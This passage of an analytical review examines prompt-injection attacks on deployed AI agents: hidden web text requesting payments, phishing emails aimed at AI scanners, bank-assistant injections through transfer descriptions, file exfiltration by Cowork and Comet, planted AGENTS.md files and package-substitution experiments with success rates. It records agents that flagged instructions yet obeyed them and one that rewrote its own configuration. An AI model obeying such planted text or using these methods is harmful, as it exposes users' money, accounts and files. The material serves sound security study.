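| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by making them include a telltale word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
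| Obtain secrets or the developer's standing instructions | 13 | 10 |

Only four of the 13 texts in the last row contained requests for secrets such as keys. The researchers have no category for payments.

Palo Alto Networks' ranking has more harmful aims near the top. Nonsense output again comes first, at 28.6%, but destroying data is second at 14.2%, and getting harmful content past an AI moderator is third at 9.5%. Unauthorised transactions make up 6.2%. The firm does not give the total behind these percentages, so 6.2% could mean a few pages or hundreds. It also rates severity by what the text asks for. A line telling a model to delete its database counts as critical even if no model that reads the page has a database. A footer notice on a personal website that asks for a company's contact list is also rated critical.

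Palo Alto Networks also identified 22 techniques that attackers use to build injections. Some hide the text from people, while others disguise or word it to get past a model's safeguards. The firm's most elaborate example is a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, whose page contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. The firm knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in real use.

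An author's intent is harder to infer from a line of text than the security firms' reports suggest. Sewani classifies one page as an attempt to steal access keys, but its text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking contests for the hidden answer players have to find. The page may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop players from using AI to solve it. Another of the ten pages asks AI summarisers to credit the site's author and to keep mentioning cows. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but gives no example of an agent that took one.

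### Requests for money

In Sewani's most striking case, a page's code contains hidden directions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Sewani argues that the exact sum and the step-by-step directions show that the author meant them for immediate use. That may be right, but the text could also be a joke. Palo Alto Networks, which had already reported the page, lists a second site with the same text, and the PayPal account has the same name as that site. A thief would be unwise to ask for money under the name of their own website. Whatever the intention, an obedient agent with access to PayPal could have sent the money.

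Palo Alto Networks found three other kinds of payment request. One page had text urging agents to donate through a site offering 3D models, another had text meant to sign the user up for a paid plan, and a third had instructions to buy a pair of running shoes. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* listed the shoe page among ten sites connected to one attacker. Adding up the cases in the firms' reports would therefore count some twice, and few separate payment requests are publicly known.

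Zscaler, also a security firm, describes a campaign that is much harder to explain as a joke. The attacker built a website that looked like the documentation for a package in Python, a common programming language, and filled it with search terms so that people and agents with installation problems would find it. The attacker used text hidden from human visitors to tell agents that a missing licence had caused an error, and that to fix it they had to buy a key for $3 by card or send a similar sum in the cryptocurrency ether. The page produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment, so an agent might have gone back to its programming job without noticing anything wrong. On the visible page, the attacker asked human developers for the same payment.

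Zscaler research director Amit Banker suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The low price would also make the request believable, since a developer might pay $3 for a key.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and pay, running it with 26 different models. Four of them paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. To show the worst that could happen, Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit and instructed it to work independently. Zscaler does not say how often it ran each model, so four out of 26 is the share of models that paid at least once, not an attack success rate.

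Zscaler ran this test in a sandbox without real funds. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler reports nothing about card payments. Even a payment of the right amount would not have proved that an agent was fooled, since a person could have made it.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that Zscaler had documented two campaigns "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler's own report shows no losses. The text is an entry in the AI incident register of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and is labelled as AI-generated. The mistake may have come from Zscaler's statement that its test demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

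The second campaign tried to make AI systems recommend a fake copy of DeBank, a website where people track their cryptocurrency. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A person who trusts the recommendation might log in to the fake site, so an agent could help the thief without having access to any account.

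### Email

Most planted text in email targets security filters that use AI to decide whether a message is dangerous. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injection attacks their firm, Sublime Security, had been seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a typical case, a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for AI scanners to classify it as benign.

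Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls text aimed at a filter "indirect" injection and text aimed at making an agent act "direct" injection. By the usual definition, both are indirect.

Some of the cases the firms count contain no instructions. In one that Sublime Security analysed, the attacker copied part of a genuine newsletter into a phishing email and hid it, to make the message look more like ordinary mail to a filter. Spammers could have tried this against older filters too. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen such cases in one week, but said, "We did not see it work."

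In October 2026, two security firms reported emails aimed at AI assistants as well as people. One of them, Barracuda, analysed messages with a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for any AI that summarised the inbox, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). If the person overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as urgent and get them to open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

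*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. They went mostly to financial controllers, appeared to come from the target company's chief executive or a co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Hidden text told any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to what looked like the accounts-payable address of the same company.

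Even if the agent had forwarded the invoice, a member of the accounts staff or an automated system would still have had to approve the payment. But an invoice forwarded from the controller's own mailbox would probably have looked more trustworthy than one from an outside sender.

Sublime Security tested the emails on several models. Some responses did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged the email as an attack and recommended that the user report it. Trent does not say which models or how many were tested, and does not describe any company where an agent forwarded the message or anyone paid.

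### From attempt to success

A survey of live content can count attempted injections but not how many succeed, because any successes would happen on users' computers and in their accounts, which researchers cannot see. But researchers can test whether models follow text taken from live pages.

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, with one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, ranging from plain text to the full server response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instructions instead of summarising the page.

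Models obeyed the planted instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models obeyed in 4.2% of their runs, and commercial models whose makers do not publish their size obeyed in 5 of 800, or 0.6%. Models obeyed most often when they were given plain text, in 3.9% of runs across all models and 8% for the small ones. Stripping a page down to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model reads it as part of the article. The complete server response had the lowest rate, 0.2%, partly because about a quarter of those runs failed with an error. Many of the pages were too long for the model to read.

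In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A warning in an agent's answer therefore does not guarantee that the agent took no action in the user's account.

These rates are for real planted text, so they are more useful for judging today's web than tests with attacks that a researcher invented. But most of that text is crude and asks for something silly, and the models had no tools and nothing to steal. A serious attacker would write better text, and a model that resists a request to put random numbers in a summary might still pay $3 for a licence that it seems to need. Khodayari and colleagues say that real agents could be either more or less susceptible.

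### Rising counts and unfamiliar attacks

Google repeated its search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It sees the increase as a sign of growing interest among attackers, which is plausible because agents that can make payments and run commands are more valuable targets than chatbots.

But Google does not give the number of cases, so the 32% rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. It also does not say whether it allowed for the size of the archive, which varies between two and three billion pages a month. A few site owners could also have caused much of the increase. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one website had 1,262 copies of a single template.

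A count of suspected injections can jump when none of the new messages contain one. Microsoft (2026) searched for email containing invisible characters, a known way of hiding instructions for a model. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), the number of matching messages rose from about 21,000 on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day. The messages turned out to be ordinary phishing. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words.

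Searching for known patterns also misses attacks that use different words. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched for phrases that do this. Google's finding that attackers are unsophisticated has the same weakness, because Google also began by searching for popular phrases. The hidden text in the $88,000 invoice emails stated a task without telling the agent to disregard anything, so a search for the usual phrases would have missed it.

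Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason. Their search could also miss injections that are inside images or in languages other than English. A website can also show its planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a clean page.

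## Researchers' tests on products in use

A researcher testing a real product writes the injected text, uses their own account or a test account as the victim, and watches what the agent does. If private data leaks, that version of the product was vulnerable to the attack under the settings the researcher used.

Researchers testing a product in use usually keep trying until an attack works and then publish that one. Their report may describe the first attempt or the fiftieth, so it does not give a success rate. Vendors often fix the flaw before the report appears, so the exact attack no longer works, though a variation might.

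### Bank assistants

The digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security firm, Blue41, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 with an injected instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer later asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the attacker's text, and passed them to its language model. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their login.

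The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone, and the customer did nothing unusual. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* lists questions about grocery and household spending among the most common its assistant receives.

The test moved no money. A customer could have lost money only by believing the message and acting on it, as with any phishing. But people usually protect themselves from phishing by checking who sent a message, and this one came from the bank's own assistant inside the bank's app. It could also mention the customer's real transactions.

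bunq already had filters against prompt injection. In Blue41's tests, a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence, but more careful wording was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data. Blue41 discussed several remedies with bunq, including giving the model fewer transaction descriptions and restricting the links it could show. Blue41 and bunq then checked together that bunq's changes worked. In a version of the report that leaves out the bank's name, Blue41 also advises banks not to let an assistant freely create links or ask for login details. That rule would probably have stopped this message even if the model had been fooled. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, which it also recommends.

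Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at the firm's own business bank, which it does not name. The bank's assistant could look up customer data and start actions such as adding a payee. The bank's website displayed the assistant's answers without making sure they were plain text, so any program code in an answer would run as part of the page, with the rights of the signed-in customer. Web developers call this cross-site scripting. The researchers used planted text to get such code into an answer.

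Researchers tried prompt injection on a banking assistant in two ways. In one, the customer uploaded an invoice containing white text on a white background and asked the assistant to add the supplier as a payee. In the other, the attacker put text in the references of two one-cent transfers, and the customer asked for a list of the month's transactions. The code only looked up the customer's email address and sent it to an outside server. According to Positive Security, the bank's extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account, but the researchers did not try to move any money.

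The transfer demonstration was less complete than the invoice one. The researchers were using their company's real account and did not want to send many suspicious payments, so they repeated some of the planted instructions in the customer's question. They showed that the assistant could turn text from payment references into code that ran, but not that an ordinary question from a customer would have caused this.

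The bank at first classified the flaw as one that customers could use only against themselves, which would have been right if an attacker had to persuade the customer to paste in strange text. After Positive Security explained further, the bank accepted that the flaw was more serious, since invoices and incoming payments come from other people. The researchers had reported the flaw on 13 July, and the bank acknowledged the report on 15 July. About two and a half hours later, it said the issue should be fixed. In a quick retest, the website seemed to display every answer as plain text.

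This repair will probably outlast a better filter because it does not depend on the model. Someone can still put misleading text in a payment reference, and the assistant may repeat it, but the browser no longer runs that text as code.

### Private files, email and cameras

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations, which an attacker could send knowing only the victim's email address. The event's title contained the injected instruction, and Gemini read it when the victim asked about upcoming events. In different versions of the attack, Gemini deleted calendar events, leaked email subject lines and operated smart home devices. On an Android phone, it opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. Some versions worked only after the victim had sent Gemini another ordinary message.

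The researchers told Google about the attacks months before publishing them. Google responded with several defences, including asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions.

Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* (2025) describes a test on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. The attacker only had to post a Reddit comment containing hidden text. When the user opened the page and clicked a button to summarise it, the hidden text led Comet to find the email address on the user's Perplexity account and request a one-time login code. Comet read the code in the user's Gmail, which was already signed in, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

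In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* (2026), the attacker sent the user a calendar invitation, and the user asked Comet to deal with it. Comet then opened folders on the user's computer, read a file and sent its contents to the attacker's website.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Cowork, an agent that does office work in folders the user chooses. The user connected a folder of property documents, added a skill from the internet that contained hidden text, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the documents. Cowork uploaded one of the files, which contained loan figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Cowork ran in a sandbox that blocked most outside connections but allowed those to Anthropic, and a list of trusted destinations gives little protection when an attacker can have an account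 at one of them.

These four demonstrations mostly involved documents, email and login codes. Only the Gemini test reached a camera, and it streamed live video through another app instead of taking a saved recording. None showed the theft of a photo collection. A folder of family photographs in Cowork would probably have been exposed in the same way as documents, because an agent that can read and upload a document can often do the same with a picture, but the researchers did not demonstrate this.

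The two Comet cases also show that a vendor's first fix may not be enough. Brave reported its attack in July 2025 and found Perplexity's first fix incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, but after publishing its report in August, Brave added that Perplexity still had not fully solved the problem. Zenity also got around Perplexity's first fix for the local-file attack, and Perplexity had to make another. Brave makes a competing browser, which gave it a reason to publicise the flaw, but it described the steps in enough detail for others to check.

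Before Cowork existed, security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to Anthropic that the same method could get files out of an earlier Claude feature. Anthropic acknowledged the problem but had not fixed it when it released Cowork.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where the user starts them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, Codex and Cursor read AGENTS.md, and Claude Code has also read it since September 2026 if it finds none of its own CLAUDE.md files. Programmers usually start an agent in a project folder whose contents they know, but some start it in their Downloads folder, where a website can save files.

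Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) begins with an incident on a customer's computer. The firm's monitoring stopped a coding agent as it was about to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as tool setup before the user's task.

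Forever saw an agent try to carry out the planted instruction on a customer's machine. This is better evidence of an agent obeying planted text in real use than anything researchers published about TrapDoor or SANDWORM_MODE. However, the evidence comes only from Forever, and Cornelißen points out that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

Nobody knows how the file got onto that computer. Forever showed one possible way by building a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the visitor's Downloads folder. Forever then tested the original file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the attacker's real package. The planted file leads the agent to change its own configuration, and the agent can then install malware or hand over the user's login token. Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

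Forever writes that an attacker needs no click from the user. In its Codex demonstration, the file downloaded when the user clicked away from the page, so the claim seems to mean that the user doesn't have to click a download link or approve the file. The file does nothing unless the user then starts an agent in the Downloads folder.

According to VPNLab, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Claude Code ran it in about half, according to rulestack, in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. These rates apply only once the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file is in ~/Downloads and an agent has started in that folder.

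Forever tried to estimate how many people could be exposed. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and VPNLab reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Each customer is a company, so one employee who did this once could place the whole company in that half. Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, which could bring an agent to a malicious page while nobody is watching.

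According to Forever, there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows an instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It compares this with a browser that displays a phishing page. The comparison is only partly convincing, because browser makers do warn people about known phishing pages. The maker of a coding agent could similarly have it ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask the user before following a new one. This would not make the model better at recognising malicious instructions, but it would remove one place where a stranger can leave them.

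### Installation guides that name unclaimed packages

Many companies publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to their website or software written for AI agents. It often contains installation instructions, so an agent does not have to read all the documentation. If a package in those instructions does not exist, anyone can register the name and decide what code the agent installs.

Pandex, an Israeli startup, searched 6,214 live web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies for names of packages and web domains that nobody had registered. It found at least one such name in each of 120 files, all on different sites (about 2% of those searched), according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026).

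Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* instead reports 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled, moved or out of date. One file can contain several references, so both figures can be right. The sources also give different totals for the files Pandex checked, 8,265 and 8,565, one of which is probably a typo.

Pandex registered a few of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact its server when someone ran them. The first contact came after four minutes. Pandex says its code ran on agents belonging to Fortune 500 companies "you have definitely heard of". It also found one case where someone else had already used the same trick to distribute real malware.

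A contact from a package proves that some machine ran it, but not that an agent was responsible. A contact after four minutes could have come from a scanner as easily as from an agent, because security companies also examine new packages automatically. Endor Labs' scanner had flagged the SANDWORM_MODE packages about as quickly. Pandex's attribution of later contacts to particular companies is therefore the more important evidence.

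The companies wrote the guides in these files themselves, presumably in good faith, and no attacker had to plant an instruction in them. The agents did what both the user and the website owner wanted. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because this is the code route, and an honest but outdated text led the agents to it.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports that in January 2026 he found an npm package name, react-codeshift, that a language model had invented. People had copied skills containing the name into more than 200 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered it before anyone else did and published an empty package, which received downloads. He writes that some agents were trying to install it.

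The companies that publish these guides could remove the danger by checking that every package and web address in them exists and belongs to the right owner. Agent makers could also have their agents check a package's age and publisher before installing it. According to Schneier on Security, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research, another AI company, did not respond to the findings.

### A skill that changed after review

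In Pandex's test, the guide stayed the same and the researchers supplied the missing package. The security firm AIR instead rewrote a web page that its skill told agents to read, leaving the skill itself unchanged. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill, called brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page with Stitch, a Google tool. It told the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation on another website, which had an official-sounding name but was controlled by AIR.

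At first, the website sent visitors to Google's documentation. AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. After many people had installed it, AIR changed the website to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files.

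Every security scanner that AIR tried had rated the skill safe. The scanners examined the skill's files but not what might later appear on the linked website. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated review of a skill with the same name and link, reported that the skill sent agents to an outside site. It still rated the skill safe and described AIR's site as "the vendor's domain". Rescanning the skill later would not have helped, because its files had not changed.

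AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. The Hacker News treats this number with caution because nobody had confirmed it and AIR was launching its own marketplace for skills. The skill's listing in a public registry, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows about 27,500 installations, which gives the number some support.

The ratio of the first number to the second doesn't show that nearly every installed copy obeyed the changed page, because the numbers may come from different dates and one person can install a skill several times. The registry also counts every installation, even if the agent never read the new page. Even if the true number were a small fraction of AIR's figure, many agents would have followed instructions that did not exist when a scanner approved the skill.

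The security firm Trail of Bits found the same weakness three weeks before AIR's test, when it got malicious skills past several scanners, including Cisco's. It concluded that an attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes, while the scanner checks one fixed version. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills which fetch outside web pages are risky because the pages can change. The warning is correct, but a salesperson who found the skill on Instagram would find it hard to follow.

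AIR and Pandex both ran code on the machines of people who had not agreed to take part. This raises an ethical question, even though the code was meant to be harmless. Their results are also more relevant to everyday use than those of the bank tests, in which researchers controlled the victim's side too. The people AIR reached had chosen their own settings and were using the skill for their own work.

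### Permissions and required clicks

Vendors often point out that an attack works only if the user has allowed something risky. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* states that Codex starts with network access off. On the user's computer, Codex also runs in a sandbox that typically limits it to the folder it is working in, and a separate policy determines when it must ask before acting. With these settings, an agent could obey an injected instruction and still be unable to send a file to the attacker.

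An agent without network access cannot download packages, so users have good reasons to allow it. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes a 2025 test in which Codex could reach only a ready-made list of sites meant for downloading dependencies. When the user asked Codex to investigate a GitHub issue, malicious text in the issue led it to connect to a server from which the attacker could control it. The researcher agreed that OpenAI had clearly warned about the risks of internet access, but he advised users to write their own list of permitted sites because the ready-made one had let the attack through.

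A safe default also gives less protection if the agent can change it. In Forever's AGENTS.md test, the planted file had the agent rewrite its own configuration.

Anthropic warned Cowork users to be careful with sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic had made Cowork for ordinary office workers, who could not be expected to recognise such actions. In PromptArmor's test, Cowork also uploaded the file without asking for approval, so the user had no obvious chance to refuse.

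Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check whether the click came from the user, so another extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attack required the user to have installed that other extension, and the attacker planted none of the text that Claude read, so this was a conventional software flaw, not prompt injection. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

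Asking an agent to check software before using it can expose the user to attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on people who ask Claude Code or Codex to review the security of someone else's library. The attacker spreads injected text through the library's source code, and the agent runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack needed no instruction file, skill or MCP server. It worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5.

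The institute used the standard configuration of Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", which reduce how often the agent stops to ask the user. Approving each command by hand would be more cautious, as a vendor could fairly point out, but it may not protect someone who asks an agent to review thousands of lines of code. That person probably doesn't have time to read the code themselves and may not be able to tell which of the agent's commands are safe.

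## Laboratory experiments on coding agents and the packages they choose

People who ask a coding agent for a feature often let the agent choose the package. An attacker who can influence that choice can get the agent to pick the attacker's package, whose code can then read private files with the user's rights. The attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent to open those files or a bank's website.

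The user loses data this way only if the agent names the package in its code or in an install command, the agent or the user installs it, the package's code runs, and that code sends data out. Researchers count success at different steps in this sequence, so a 100% rate in one experiment can indicate less risk to the user than a 30% rate in another.

### Names that models invent

An attacker who learns which package names a language model tends to invent can register one, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift, and wait for someone to install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Spracklen and colleagues had used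 the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's test, was 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least among leading models.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. An attacker who registered one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of these names. Few people seem to be registering invented names. About six months after the models invented 2,282 names, people had registered 25 of them, and some of those people may have been researchers protecting the names. One of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov also found at least 23 names that models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under them.

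Churilov's models only answered questions. An agent with tools might look up a package and notice that it doesn't exist, or it might try to install it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested complete products in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, using invented names of code repositories and skills instead of packages. When a user asks for a popular project by name, the agent has to work out which GitHub account it belongs to, and it often guesses wrong. The researchers had registered some of these wrong guesses. Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched their repository in 7 of 20 attempts and ran their code in 5 of those 7 (25% overall). GitHub's Copilot Chat also fetched it in 7 of 20 attempts, but ran the code all 7 times.

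An agent can also pick up an invented package name from a skill. The name react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real packages, first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written skills that someone added to a GitHub project in October 2025. An empty package that Eriksen published under that name had about 74 downloads on the first day, as many as scanners and automatic copying normally produce, and then one to four a day. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, though people following the same skills could also have produced them.

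### Names that an attacker chooses

An attacker can publish a package first and then plant text that leads agents to prefer it. The risk from this attack depends on whether the attacker can get the text in front of an agent and whether the agent obeys it, whereas the risk from invented package names depends on how often models err. Some researchers call both problems "hallucination", which is confusing because a model that uses a package it was told to use has not made anything up. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) describes a case in between, in which a skill's harmless-looking instructions named no particular package but made models invent more package names. The attacker would still have to register names that the models invent.

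Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested package names chosen by an attacker. They added text to an ordinary instruction file, telling the agent to use the attacker's package instead of a well-known one such as numpy, a Python library for numerical work. The assumed attacker can publish the file and the package and can practise on their own agent, but knows nothing about the victim's agent, model or task. The researchers built substitutes for ten Python packages, each of which worked like the original but also printed a message when a program used it.

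The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: 981 short programs to write from scratch, 772 data-science problems and 43 changes to existing projects. In the main experiment, an open-source agent called OpenHands worked on the short programs with each of five open models. On average, it imported the attacker's package in 79.3% of the tasks where it would normally have used the real one. The code ran and triggered the package's message in 67.7% of the tasks where it would have run without the attack.

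The baselines here are other attack methods, because no agent would name these packages unprompted. Wang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a method that reached only 15.0% and 11.4%, and theirs is more than five times as effective as that one. The improvement is closer to twofold over the best of the five rival methods, which averaged about 45% and 34% in their results table.

In the main experiment, the attacker practised on the same agent and model that the victim used, although the assumed attacker would not know which these were. The researchers therefore also tested text prepared on OpenHands against commercial products. Cursor put the attacker's package in its code in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package and the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 31% to 59% of tasks. The attack was generally less effective when the real package was very popular, perhaps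 because models have seen many examples of its correct use. When the agent program was kept the same, more capable models were more likely to obey the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models following instructions more faithfully.

The rate fell to 18.6% for changes to existing projects, where the planted text was a smaller part of what the agent had to read. This benchmark is the closest of the three to everyday programming, but it is also the smallest, so the figure is rough.

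Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, put the text in a skill instead. Their attacker can change the skill's wording and query a model while preparing it, but can't change the model or the user's request. They tested five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and no commercial agents. On their main set of Python prompts, the models named the attacker's package in 35% to 100% of answers, compared with 7% to 87.5% for the baseline, a plain recommendation in the skill. The largest model had the highest rate in both cases, so the more elaborate attack raised its rate only from 87.5% to 100%. On popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the attack's rate was lower, at 21% to 62%.

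The 100% figure needs some care because the published percentages are consistent with only a few dozen test prompts per model. Liu and colleagues also wanted an upper limit, so they did not require the text to be inconspicuous in the main experiments. The attack stopped working altogether when they removed the package's name from the skill or heavily obscured it, so someone who looked up every package mentioned in a skill would have a fair chance of finding the problem.

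### Instructions that arrive while the agent works

An attacker may also be able to reply to the agent directly. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagined two developers working on a to-do list program. One runs the server, and the other asks a coding agent to repair a failing test that uses it. The attacker controls the server and puts instructions in its error messages, but has no access to the other developer's computer, agent or model. The agent needs the error messages to find the fault, so it can't ignore them.

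Fu and colleagues built the program in Python, Go, Java and Rust. They tested five models in mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, with ten attack goals and 15 trials for each combination of language, model and goal. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%), including all 300 trials in which the goal was to install an untrusted package or add it to the project's list of dependencies.

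Commercial agents resisted the attacks better overall. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate on the Python program was 84.7% in mini-swe-agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 98.0% in mini-swe-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. But attacks that aimed to get a package installed still succeeded in 93.3% of trials on Codex and in all trials on Claude Code. The commercial agents were much better at refusing conspicuous requests, such as changing file permissions. Installing a missing package is a normal way to fix a failing test, so the request itself gives little reason for suspicion.

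Where the text appeared made a large difference. For three other goals, Fu and colleagues gave mini-swe-agent the same text in either a debugging document or an error message. The text worked in 8.9% of trials with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.2% with Sonnet 4.5 when it was in the document, and in 93.3% and 97.8% when it was in the error message. Wang and colleagues obtained much higher rates from an instruction file than Fu and colleagues did from the debugging document. A likely explanation is that agents treat an instruction file as guidance they are supposed to follow, and a debugging document as something to consult.

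### How the rate depends on the outcome

Wang and colleagues examined what Claude Code did, step by step, in 87 tasks that called for numpy:

- In 27 tasks, it used the attacker's package and the attack succeeded.
- In 33, it first wrote code that imported the package, then went back to numpy when the import failed because the package was not yet installed.
- In 16, it recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused.
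- In 11, it used numpy without mentioning the instruction.

The success rate is 69% (60 out of 87) if success means that the agent wrote the attacker's package into its code at any point, and 31% if the package has to be in the finished code and run. These tests cannot show how often an attacker would obtain data, because the package only printed a message.

The 33 reversals also depended on the package being absent from the machine. The researchers deliberately left it off so that the agent would have to install it, but Claude Code often didn't install it. If an earlier task had already installed the package, the import would have worked, and many of those 33 failures might have been successes. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent recognised the planted text as an attack in its reasoning but complied anyway.

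The gap between how often an agent names a package and how often its code runs that package can be even wider. OpenHands with Tencent's Hy3-Preview model imported the fake numpy in 93.6% of tasks, but the resulting code ran and used it in only 20.8%.

| Experiment | Package named | Package installed | Its code ran | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, five open models, main prompts | 35–100% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
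| Wang and colleagues, OpenHands, five open models | 79.3% | No separate count | 67.7% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Code, numpy tasks | 69% at some point, 31% in the finished code | No separate count | 31% | Not tested |
| Fu and colleagues, Codex | Counted with installation | 93.3% installed or listed as a dependency | Not tested | Fake SSH key 93.3%, fake API key 86.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, Claude Code | Counted with installation | 100% installed or listed as a dependency | Not tested | Fake SSH key 60.0%, fake API key 53.3% |

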